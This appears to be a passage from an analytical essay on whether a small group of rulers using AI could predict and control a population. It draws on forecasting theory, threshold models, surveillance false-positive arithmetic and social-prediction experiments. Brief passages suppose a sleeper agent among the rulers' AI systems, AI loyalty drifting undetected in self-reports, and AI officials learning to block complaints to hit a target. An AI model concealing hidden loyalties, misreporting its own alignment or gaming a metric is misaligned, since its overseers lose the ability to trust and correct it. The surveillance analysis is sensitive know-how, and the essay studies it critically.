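Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, replied that forecasters can allow for the effect of publishing a forecast. Suppose a ministry forecasts what share of drivers will use a bridge. If it forecast 0%, 80% would use the bridge because they would expect it to be empty, and every ten points added to the forecast would lower that share by six points. Only 32% would come if the ministry forecast 80%,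 but a forecast of 50% would be correct.

Some forecast always matches the outcome it leads to if the response is continuous, meaning that a slightly different forecast leads to a slightly different outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) show why in *Performative Prediction* with a graph of the outcome against the forecast, both from 0 to 100%. The forecast equals the outcome along the diagonal. The curve has to start on or above the diagonal and end on or below it, so a continuous curve must touch it somewhere.

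When the response to a forecast changes abruptly at a threshold, there may be no forecast that remains correct once people act on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which a government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%, and the outbreak stays small. Otherwise it does nothing and the outbreak is large. Any single forecast of that chance is therefore wrong, but two conditional forecasts, "small with distancing" and "large without", are both right. An adviser to the twelve could likewise forecast the chance of mutiny with a pay rise and without one, which the rulers also need to know to decide whether to raise pay.

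Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that, even where a correct public forecast exists, the forecaster must know exactly how people respond in order to find it, including how far they believe the forecast. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

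The effect of a forecast also depends on whether people want to do what others do. Drivers avoid a road they expect to be full, which moves traffic back towards a moderate level. Bank customers who expect a run join it. If customers fully believe the government, a forecast that everyone will withdraw their money comes true, and so does a forecast that nobody will. A trusted ruler can then choose the outcome by choosing the forecast, and the main obstacle is being believed.

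### Learning people or steering them

Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name "performative prediction". They studied models that make millions of individual predictions and, once in use, change the data that engineers train the next version on. In the bridge example, if the ministry simply forecast last week's traffic each time, its forecasts would run 80%, 32%, 61%, 44%, 54%, approaching 50%. Each miss would be 0.6 times the one before. If drivers reacted so strongly that this factor was above one, the misses would grow. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version, in which repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough compared with how sharply the model's measured error rises as its fit worsens.

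A model is "stable" when the data it helps to create give no reason to change it, but a stable model is not necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a simple formula in which the true probability moves some fraction of the way towards the forecast. If a province has a 20% chance of revolt and its rulers forecast 60%, heavy-handed precautions that move the true probability halfway to the forecast would raise it to 40%. The rulers would then see more unrest there than in other provinces and feel that their suspicion was justified.

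*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react. In the Covid example, the forecaster could announce 50% or 51% at random. A large outbreak would follow about half the time, so the forecasts would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless. The paper also shows that calibrated forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

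Hardt and Mendler-Dünner identify two ways to score well at prediction, which they call learning and steering. A video site can learn what a viewer likes, or it can steer the viewer by putting a film at the top of the page, which makes them more likely to watch it. A ministry that forecast no protests in the capital and then closed every square to prevent them would have an excellent Brier score. Accurate forecasts under a powerful ruler may therefore be weak evidence that the ruler understands the country, or that the forecasts would stay accurate if the ruler lost the power to steer.

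### Whether secrecy helps

The twelve rulers can keep their forecasts private. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, a private forecast has no effect on events, so it can't defeat itself. But a forecast is only useful to rulers if they act on it, and people who see those actions may respond in ways that make the forecast wrong.

The adviser described earlier watches 1,000 garrisons and gives fifteen of them a 60% chance of mutiny. If the rulers send inspectors only to those fifteen, every officer who sees an inspector learns that the garrison is under suspicion. The plotters might give up, or they might mutiny immediately. The rulers could also inspect another 85 garrisons chosen at random, so that a visited garrison has only a 15% chance of being one of the fifteen. This would hide most of the forecast but require almost seven times as many inspections. Raising every soldier's pay or rotating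 all officers every two years would hide it completely, but only because those measures don't depend on the forecast.

Keeping a forecast secret helps most when the response to it is also hidden. If AI systems respond to a worrying forecast about a garrison by reading its messages more closely, nobody there sees any difference. But the rulers eventually have to arrest the officers who are plotting, and every other plotter then learns something about what the rulers can foresee.

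### Opponents who toss a coin

Some people have strong reasons to be unpredictable. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player chooses by a fair toss, a first player who guesses heads with probability q wins with probability ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ whatever q is. Superintelligence and a complete record of every past game would not improve the first player's odds.

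Suppose a courier carries messages between two plotters every night, choosing between two roads by coin toss, and the rulers have one patrol. The rulers can only guess which road to watch, so they catch the courier half the time. That is still enough for very effective policing, since the chance of getting through ten nights in a row is 1 in 1,024. Even with a hundred roads and one patrol, the courier has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. Rulers with enough patrols to cover every road don't need to predict the courier's route.

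The result of the toss also has to stay secret. If a courier picks a route by coin toss, a camera outside the courier's house still shows which way the courier turns. Colonels who pick the date of a coup at random must tell their units the date, and the AI systems may intercept the message. Randomizing the date makes it unpredictable but doesn't hide the colonels' wish to rebel.

Randomness is far more dangerous to a ruler when an opponent needs to succeed only once. If only one of two palaces has guards, an assassin who picks a palace at random avoids them half the time. The rulers can't rely on stopping later attacks, so they would have to guard both palaces or find the assassin beforehand.

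### Crowds that tip

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described another source of surprise in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join in. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, so the two crowds would look practically identical in an opinion poll.

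A large crowd has many people at each threshold, so one person rarely matters this much, but the overall distribution of thresholds still does. Suppose thresholds average 25% of the crowd and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, meaning about two thirds of people are within 12 points of the average. The riot stops with about 4% taking part, but if the standard deviation is 12.5 points, nearly everyone riots. A ruler trying to predict the outcome would have to measure the spread of thresholds across a whole country to within half a point.

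Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that interactions in a complex system can amplify or dampen a stimulus. Researchers may work out how often large responses occur without being able to predict which stimulus will cause one. Experiments on which songs become hits suggest the same.

### Why revolutions surprise people

Thresholds are hard to measure even when people are honest, and the economist Timur Kuran argued that people living under a feared government often hide their real political views because they fear the consequences of stating them. He called this preference falsification, and in *Now Out of Never* (1991) he used it to explain the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. Each person weighs the discomfort of hiding their views against the risk of speaking out, which falls as more people speak. Discontent can therefore grow for years while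 public behaviour stays the same. Then a small event brings a few people onto the streets, each newcomer makes it safer for others to join, and the government discovers that many of its apparent supporters were pretending.

The people involved in a revolution are as surprised by it as anyone, because each knows only their own private opinion. Kuran recalls that weeks before the Russian revolution of February 1917, Lenin thought the great upheaval might not come in his lifetime. A few months after the Berlin Wall opened, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had completely surprised them. The East German government had been surprised too, despite its enormous security service.

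AI monitoring could weaken this argument. A system that read private messages, or noticed who stopped clapping first, might estimate hidden opinions better than any informer. But people who trust nobody won't put their opinions in writing. A threshold also describes what someone would do in a situation that hasn't arisen, and people may not know their own. At best, a ruler could reasonably hope to learn that the country has become fragile, without knowing what would trigger an uprising.

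That may be enough, because an unpredictable cascade can be easy to stop. In Granovetter's crowd, police could limit the riot to three people by removing the person with threshold 3 before it started, without knowing whether the full riot would have happened. They would have to avoid angering the others, though, since a brutal arrest can lower their thresholds.

### Control without foresight

The main reply to all five arguments is that a ruler can rely on detect-and-respond control, which, like a thermostat, needs no long-range forecast. Popper recommended something like it for free societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his "piecemeal social engineering" assumes that nobody can know the future, so a government should pursue one aim at a time, watch for unintended effects and correct them. Popper relied on open criticism to reveal those effects, whereas the twelve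 would rely on sensors.

Frequent correction can also keep errors from growing. Suppose unrest doubles every week if left alone, and each week the rulers undo 60% of it. It then shrinks by a fifth each week, since 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If they undo only 40%, it grows by a fifth each week. As long as the rulers can remove more than half of the unrest in each doubling period, they can keep it shrinking no matter how far ahead they can predict.

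W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), summarized his law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as "only variety can destroy variety". Under this law, such a controller needs enough different responses to handle the different situations it faces. Suppose twelve kinds of trouble can arise, the ruler has three responses, and no response turns two different troubles into the same result. Then the twelve troubles will lead to at least four different results (12 ÷ 3), however the ruler matches responses to troubles. To get the same result every time, the ruler needs at least twelve responses.

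AI could supply much of the variety. A human bureaucracy applies a few standard procedures to everyone, while millions of AI agents could deal with each village differently. The rulers could also reduce the variety they face by banning meetings, closing borders and making every workplace run the same way. Or they could accept a wider range of outcomes, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's dominant institution would if it ignored most of what people do.

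Ashby's law does not rule out a few people controlling many. One response can deal with any number of problems if it has the same effect on all of them. Cutting off a city's electricity, for example, would interrupt many kinds of plot. Having enough responses does not guarantee control either, because the controller must also know which one to use.

Helbing (2011) was more pessimistic in *FuturICT*, a proposal for a huge European research project. He argued that strongly connected societies change faster, suffer more extreme events and leave few opportunities for outside control, and that even the most powerful computers could not optimise them in real time. The proposal gives no measurements to support these claims. The claim about speed is harder to dismiss than the one about optimisation, because rulers who want only to stay in power do not need to optimise society.

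### When the response comes too late

Suppose a hostile crowd starts with ten people and doubles every hour, and the police can disperse up to a thousand. The rulers have about six and a half hours before the crowd is too large to disperse. If it doubles every ten minutes, they have 66 minutes. Better monitoring helps only a little, for the same reason that better measurement adds little to a forecast. Noticing the crowd at ten people instead of eighty gains three doublings, which is three hours in the slow case and half an hour in the fast one. Responding faster, or slowing the crowd's growth by shutting off phones and trains, may help more than adding another million cameras.

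Some events, such as the release of an engineered virus or the killing of the only ruler the army obeys, cannot be corrected once they happen. The rulers have to stop them during the preparations, and have to succeed almost every time. If somebody makes one serious attempt a year to end the regime, the rulers would have to stop about 99.93% of the attempts to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

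A threat to the rulers can also develop without leaving anything to detect. A conspiracy leaves evidence such as meetings, purchases and messages. In Kuran's account, the crowds of 1989 needed no conspiracy, because millions of people had privately become ready to join a protest that nobody had planned. A sleeper agent among the rulers' AI systems could be just as hard to detect.

A controller can also fail slowly. If a thermostat's thermometer drifts upward by a tenth of a degree a year, the room will be five degrees too cold after fifty years, and no alarm will have sounded. If rulers asked their AI systems to report on the systems' own loyalty, that loyalty could drift undetected in the same way.

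## Theoretical limits on what rulers can learn and steer

Control by detecting and responding to threats works only if rulers can tell real threats from harmless oddities. This is hard when threats are rare and people have reasons to hide what they know. A ruler who knows what is wrong may still not know how to fix it.

### A hundred plotters among ten million people

Suppose 100 people in a population of 10 million are plotting against the government. An AI system screens the whole population, flagging 99% of the plotters and 1% of everyone else. It flags 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so a flagged person has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a plotter.

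The rulers can change how suspicious someone has to look before the system flags them. A lower threshold catches more plotters but also more innocent people, whose arrests cause resentment, while a higher one misses more plotters. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* and argue that no amount of processing power can remove it. This claim is too strong, because better AI could lower the 1% error rate. A system that wrongly flagged one person in a million would flag only ten innocent people. But no amount of processing power can distinguish a plotter from an innocent person if their records look the same.

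The rulers could also test the suspects again. If a second test is just as accurate and its errors are independent of those of the first, 98 plotters and 1,000 innocent people remain. A third such test leaves 97 plotters and about 10 innocent people.

Different systems' errors are rarely independent, though. Three colonels who meet at night to play cards leave the same phone records as three who meet to plan a coup, and a second system reading those records will probably make the same mistake. Even a few innocent people who look guilty on every test greatly raise the share of false alarms.

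| Share of the 100,000 innocent suspects who fail every test | Innocent people left after three tests | Chance that a remaining suspect is a plotter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,010 | 9% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1% |

Using several AI reviewers may not help much, because they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers of many language models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct link between them. The more accurate models also made more similar errors.

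Cheap AI review removes one bottleneck, the time of human officers. If officers spent a week on each of the 100,000 suspects, the work would occupy about 2,000 of them for a year. At the $1 to $5 an hour estimated earlier for an AI watcher, forty hours on each suspect would cost $4 million to $20 million in total. But the results would be more accurate only if the reviewers found new evidence, for example by listening to the colonels' card game. AI agents can already gather some kinds of evidence. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which agents searched public information on their own and built comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets.

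### What frightened people tell a ruler

In late 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu spoke to a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest, and was visibly shocked when people jeered. He was dead within four days. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes him as a victim of a problem that the economist Ronald Wintrobe identified. The more people fear a ruler, the less they dare to say anything displeasing. A powerful ruler therefore knows less about what people think and has more reason to feel insecure.

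In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, the public always cheers a popular ruler and may cheer an unpopular one out of fear. Suppose a ruler has a 30% chance of being popular. If the public would cheer an unpopular ruler only 10% of the time, cheers raise that chance to 81%. If, because of repression, the public would cheer an unpopular ruler 90% of the time, cheers raise it only to 32%.

The ruler then has to decide whether to pay for a security operation against a revolt that may not be coming. In a mildly repressive country, the cheers are believable, so the opposition stays at home and the ruler doesn't need the operation. In a very repressive one, nobody believes the cheers, but the ruler sends out the security forces because they are already on the payroll. The ruler is in danger at levels of repression between these two, where an operation is still expensive and the ruler may gamble that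 the cheers are sincere.

AI could move a regime out of this dangerous middle range. If robot soldiers cost almost nothing to deploy, the twelve rulers could keep them on the streets permanently without knowing whether anyone supported the government. Force can keep a regime in power even when surveillance fails to prevent unrest. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that AI cameras did not stop millions of Iranians from protesting in January 2026, and that the regime survived through violence that may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

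A ruler can also prevent some revolts by holding a partly honest election. Suppose both sides think there is a 46% chance that the ruler is popular, and the opposition will revolt unless the chance is at least 60%. Victory in a completely rigged election would persuade nobody. But if a popular ruler would always win and an unpopular one would win 57% of the time, a victory raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 60%, just enough to prevent a revolt. The ruler then survives 77% of the time, compared with 46% under a fully honest election.

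The model assumes that the ruler and the opposition see the same public signs of support. A ruler whose AI could read private opinion would know more than the opposition and might avoid the dilemma.

### Training AI on censored speech

An AI system needs examples of discontent to learn to recognise it, and repression makes those examples scarce. The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts named this difficulty in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023). In a repressive country, people's posts show what they are prepared to say in public, and a model trained on those posts may not recognise what they would say in a crisis.

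Yang tested this with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge how politically sensitive a post was. Yang applied it to 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter (Farrell 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*). Adding more censored posts to the training data hardly improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly. Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises.

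The experiment was about recognising forbidden posts, which is easier than estimating how many people would join a revolt. It also suggests that a repressive government benefits from having freer countries to learn from. A world government would be rid of such countries, which Caplan saw as a threat to totalitarian rule, but it would also lose the data they provide. Foreign posts are an imperfect substitute for domestic ones, since people abroad talk about different things and censored users keep inventing new puns and euphemisms, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, points out.

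Censorship could also bias the rulers' own AI advisers. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (Amed and Knockel, 2025) warns that language models trained on state-censored text are more likely to give answers that agree with the state. A ruler who asked such a model about the public mood might get back the government's propaganda.

### Watching what people do

Sensors don't depend on what people say. They can record who meets whom, who withdraws savings and who stops coming to work. Even systems built to censor speech can be more useful for monitoring people. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) found that automated and human censorship decisions in China differed notably, and concluded that the automated system's main strength was profiling users on a large scale.

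But people also change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. They leave their phones at home, switch to private chats or wear masks. During China's protests against Covid restrictions in 2022, people held up blank sheets of paper, which had no forbidden words for a filter to detect.

People who hide from monitoring can leave traces by doing so. Suppose the army has 1,000 colonels, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaving their phone at home on any given evening. There are 166 million possible groups of three, and each has a one in a million chance that all three members leave their phones at home. About 166 innocent groups would look suspicious every evening. Almost none would do so two evenings in a row by chance, so the rulers could quickly narrow the list by waiting. They would still have to rule out shared habits, such as a weekly football match where nobody carries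 a phone.

Plotters who give up their phones also have to meet in person, which slows them down and limits how many people they can recruit. Monitoring might therefore make a coup much harder to organise even if the ruler learns very little about what the colonels think.

### Knowledge scattered across a country

Running an economy takes far more knowledge than finding plotters. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in a 1945 essay that no board could have that information. Millions of people each know something useful about current local conditions, such as which lorry is travelling half empty. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words or soon goes out of date.

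Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI would weaken Hayek's objection in two ways. It can turn local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, and it allows the headquarters to process much more data at once. They model a headquarters dealing with N local managers, of whom it can handle only K. Central control is certain to be more efficient if

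λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)),

where λ is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters coordinates it with the others', and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could achieve alone.

With 100 managers and an α of 0.2, if headquarters can handle only 20 of them, coordination has to make their effort about six times more valuable to guarantee that central control is better. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, coordination has to make their effort only 1.2 times more valuable.

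Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to American retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. The four largest retailers' share of sales has grown from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Some writers on the left, including Phillips and Rozworski, see the planning systems of large corporations as a possible basis for socialism.

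A retailer's success is weak evidence that a whole economy can be planned, because the retailer buys and sells at prices that other people's choices help to set. Hayek's ally Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership, machines and factories would have no genuine prices, so planners could not tell where they would be most valuable.

The economist Avi Goldfarb objects that AI could just as easily decentralise an economy. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb observes that headquarters often has know-how that local managers lack, for example in marketing or supply chains. If AI supplied that know-how, a café owner might no longer need the franchise company. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about command economies. But the case for decentralisation depends on many people having access to powerful AI, and a small group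 in control of a country could prevent that.

### Whether more computing answers Hayek

More computing power would help a planner handle the volume of information, and cheap sensors could show which lorries were half empty. But a factory manager who expects to lose any spare stock has a reason to hide it. Faster analysis of the manager's reports won't reveal the hidden stock, although cameras in the warehouse might.

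Some of the knowledge an economy needs does not exist yet. Nobody knows whether people will like a new product until someone tries to sell it. A planner could run such trials, but would have to let many of them fail, including some that looked pointless to officials in the capital.

People may also stop producing knowledge once a machine makes the decisions. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, managers who own their shops have more reason to learn local tastes, because the knowledge is worth something to them even if they leave the company. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. People add to public knowledge as they learn things for themselves, so AI agents that make learning less worthwhile could gradually erode the knowledge everyone uses and, in the extreme case, eliminate it. Unless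 AI could make the discoveries itself, this would slowly become a problem for a planner, who might not notice it for years.

### Making a country legible

The political scientist James C. Scott studied how states make societies "legible". Officials can't deal with every detail of people's lives, so they sort them into categories they can count and compare. In Anastasopoulos and Lian's summary, Scott warned that grand plans based on these simplifications eventually conflict with local knowledge and how people really behave.

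China's Covid health code gave most people one of three colours, and a change of colour could stop someone from travelling or leaving home. In 2022, during a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. As a result, a red code no longer reliably indicated a risk of infection.

AI needs less simplification than a human official. Instead of using three colours, it could keep a detailed record of every person and treat each case differently. That answers part of Scott's criticism, but the rulers still have to decide what the system should record and what counts as disloyal. If they are wrong about what matters, more detail will not correct them. People would also learn which details affected their treatment and start to manage those details.

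### Rewarding the wrong thing

When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose the twelve rulers divide the country into 100 districts and find that complaints help predict unrest. Riots break out within a year in 12 of the 20 districts with many complaints, but in only 4 of the 80 with few.

The rulers decide to promote officials who keep complaints low. In 5 of the 20 troubled districts, the officials repair the roads and pay overdue wages, and there are no riots. In the other 15, they refuse to accept complaints, and 9 of those districts have riots as before. The other 80 districts don't change.

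| | Districts with few complaints | Riots in those districts | Districts with many complaints | Riots in those districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 80 | 4 (5%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| After the reward | 100 | 13 (13%) | 0 | 0 |

The policy has cut riots from 16 to 13, but the rulers have lost their warning system. Previously they could send police to 20 districts and be ready for 12 of the 16 riots. If they now choose 20 districts at random, they can expect to be ready for two or three of the 13.

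The same numbers illustrate the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. A statistical pattern reflects how people behave under the existing policy, so it may not hold under a new policy that changes their incentives. In the old data, 5% of districts with few complaints had riots. A forecaster who trusted that pattern would have expected 5 riots once all 100 districts had few complaints, but 13 happened. To predict the effect of the reward, the forecaster needed to know how officials would respond to it.

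Stalin's secret police had incentives of this kind. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin 2006) explains that officers knew their superiors judged them on whether they met their targets. A July 1937 order set regional limits that added up to 268,950 executions and prison sentences, and invited officials to ask for higher ones. The operation ended with 767,397 sentences, a total that reflects what officers thought Moscow wanted far more than how many enemies Stalin had.

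AI could make cheating harder. The rulers could compare complaints with camera footage, keep some of their measures secret, or send inspectors to districts at random. They could also replace the officials with AI systems that had no careers to protect. But if engineers trained those systems to keep complaints low, the systems might learn to block complaints as well.

### Predicting a mutiny and preventing one

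Steering requires knowing what would happen if the rulers acted differently, and even a very accurate forecaster can lack this causal knowledge. Suppose the rulers have 1,000 garrisons and send inspectors to the 100 that seem most troubled. Twenty of those 100 mutiny, compared with 9 of the 900 that aren't inspected. An inspected garrison is therefore 20 times as likely to mutiny, and an AI system could rightly use inspections as a warning sign. But this doesn't show that inspections cause mutinies, because the rulers chose to inspect the garrisons that already seemed most troubled.

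The rulers could learn how inspections affect mutinies by choosing 50 of the 100 troubled garrisons by lottery the next year and inspecting only those. If 10 of the inspected garrisons mutiny and 15 of the others do, the inspections probably help, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance. A small group in full control could run many such experiments without asking for consent, and AI could design them and analyse the results.

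Rare events are much harder to study in this way. Suppose a pay rise would halve the yearly risk of mutiny from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect by the usual statistical standard, the rulers would need to observe about 4,700 garrisons with the pay rise and 4,700 without it for a year. With only 1,000 garrisons in total, the experiment would take more than nine years. By then the soldiers and their grievances might have changed, and news of the pay rise would have reached the garrisons that didn't get it.

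Rulers can't answer some questions by experiment. A country has only one succession at a time, so they can't try two heirs and compare the results a century later. They would have to rely on simulations, historical cases and theory, and could not easily tell whether these were right.

### A ruler with no plan except to stay

Wintrobe's *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990) distinguishes two extreme kinds of dictator. A totalitarian wants as much power over the population as possible, while a "tin-pot" dictator wants to spend as little as possible on staying in office and enjoy the palaces and Swiss bank accounts.

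Hayek's and Scott's arguments are a much bigger problem for a totalitarian ruler than for a tin-pot one. A tin-pot ruler doesn't need an efficient economy or a population with the right beliefs, only enough revenue to pay for security and luxuries. But Wintrobe's model implies that a tin-pot regime becomes more repressive when the economy declines, and bad economic policy could end the regime if a richer neighbour built a stronger army.

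An autocrat may not need to know much about public opinion to stay in power. One reader objected to Farrell's argument, pointing out that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially reliable data on what people think. The reader attributed the party's survival to its cohesive elite and close ties with the army.

False alarms also matter less to a ruler who is willing to punish innocent people. Gregory and colleagues model a dictator who faces a revolt if enemies exceed a certain share of the population. Suppose 10% of people are enemies and the dictator can safely tolerate 5%. With perfect information, the dictator would kill or imprison 5.3% of the population, all of them enemies. If the secret police classify each person correctly 90% of the time, that share rises to 11%, and half of the victims are innocent. At 80% accuracy, it rises to 19%, and more than two thirds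 are innocent.

Better AI would spare many of those people, but the model also implies that accurate information makes repression more attractive relative to elections. The model leaves out the anger that Anastasopoulos and Lian expect false arrests to cause. If each wrongful arrest turned two of the victim's relatives into enemies, a dictator with poor information could create more enemies than the police removed.

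A ruler who fears only a coup can avoid most of the false-alarm problem by watching fewer people. Suppose 500 officers are in a position to seize power and five of them are plotting. The test that flagged 100,000 innocent people in a population of 10 million would most likely find all five plotters and flag about five innocent officers. The ruler could investigate all ten thoroughly. But these officers would know more than anyone else about how the monitoring worked, and some of them might be running it.

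## Experiments on predicting individual lives and popular success

Monitoring would give rulers far more data about the people they fear, but more data does not always improve predictions much. Researchers have measured how much it improves predictions about songs, tweets, school grades and births, though nobody has run such a test on people plotting against their rulers.

### The same songs in eight worlds

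Nobody can rerun a country's history to see whether a surprise would happen again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a small-scale version of such a test in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly users of a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero.

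The researchers measured unpredictability by how much a song's share of downloads differed between worlds. If a song got 2% of the downloads in one world, 5% in another and 11% in a third, the gaps would be 3, 6 and 9 points, for an average of 6. The average gap was larger between worlds with download counts than between groups of visitors who chose independently. It was larger still in a second experiment, where the site made the counts harder to ignore by listing songs in order of popularity. Stronger social influence also made the hits bigger, even as it became harder to predict which songs would be hits.

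Quality still mattered. The songs that independent visitors liked best never did very badly in any of the eight worlds, and the ones they liked least never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

The worlds had identical songs and indistinguishable groups of visitors, so Salganik, Dodds and Watts concluded that learning more about the songs or the visitors would not be enough to remove the unpredictability. A forecaster who knew exactly who would arrive, in what order, and how each visitor would react to the counts might still do better. But even a ruler with a complete file on every citizen would not know the order in which people would act, and small differences at the start can decide the outcome, as in Granovetter's model of a riot.

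Making a song popular is easier than predicting which song will become popular, if you control the download counts. *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 people, inverted the songs' popularity, so that visitors saw false information about what others liked. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A ruler who controlled the main social media site might likewise make a slogan popular without being able to predict which one would otherwise have won. But downloading a bad song carries little risk, and people deciding whether to join a revolt have much stronger reasons to find out what others really think.

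### How far a tweet will spread

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict popularity with far more data. They collected 852 million tweets with links to popular websites, posted by about 51 million people in February 2015. They trained models on the first three weeks of tweets and predicted how many retweets each tweet from the last week would get.

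They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Information about a tweet's content, including how well the same link had done before, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the person who posted it, such as their number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding that person's past success raised the score to 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete data. Past success alone did almost as well as all the information together. With an R² of 0.48, the typical error is only 28% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average.

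The other half of the variation could be due to poor models or to luck. To separate the two, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million accounts in which each account that received a post had a fixed chance of passing it to each neighbour. They ran 8 billion cascades and gave an ideal forecaster the starting account and the exact chance of transmission, so any remaining error had to come from luck.

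The ideal forecaster's R² fell from 0.93 when every post was equally catchy to 0.60 when catchiness varied by 15% between posts, even though the forecaster still knew how catchy each one was. R² probably fell because catchier posts have larger and more variable cascades. Errors in the forecaster's knowledge also lowered R² substantially. In one set of simulations with equally catchy posts, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in estimating catchiness rose from 20% to 30%.

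The simulation makes it plausible that luck explains much of the error in predictions about real tweets, but it can't be used to measure how much, because real people do not pass on posts with fixed probabilities. Some of what appears as luck in the simulation might in reality be the effect of a bad mood or a free evening, which close monitoring could detect.

Martin and colleagues deliberately excluded forecasts made after a tweet had begun to spread. Such forecasts are generally much more accurate, because posts that do well early tend to keep doing well, but they don't help anyone write a popular tweet. They would help a censor, because a censor with enough time to delete the few rumours that start spreading doesn't need to predict in advance which ones will.

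### Six outcomes at age fifteen

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested predictions about individual families. In the challenge, 160 teams received data on 4,242 American families with children born in large cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and the children, tested the children, and visited their homes. By the time each child was nine, they had collected 12,942 variables about the family.

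The teams predicted six outcomes for when the child was fifteen: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had taken part in job training. The teams could train their models on the real outcomes for half of the families. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

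The best predictions were poor. The top R² scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes (Salganik and Edin 2024, *The unpredictability of life outcomes*). For grades, the typical error was only 10% smaller than it would be from guessing the average every time. A simple model did almost as well as the winners and better than many teams. Its four variables were the mother's race, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine.

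The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They mostly failed on the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes. Only 6% of the families in the training data had experienced an eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, and the errors for those families were large. This matters for a ruler trying to identify dangerous people, who would also be unusual cases.

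Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview about the results that he doubted "some magical 13,001st variable" would make a huge difference. He was less sure about the effect of adding more families, and said "who knows?" about having a million times as many.

### Whether total monitoring would remove the errors

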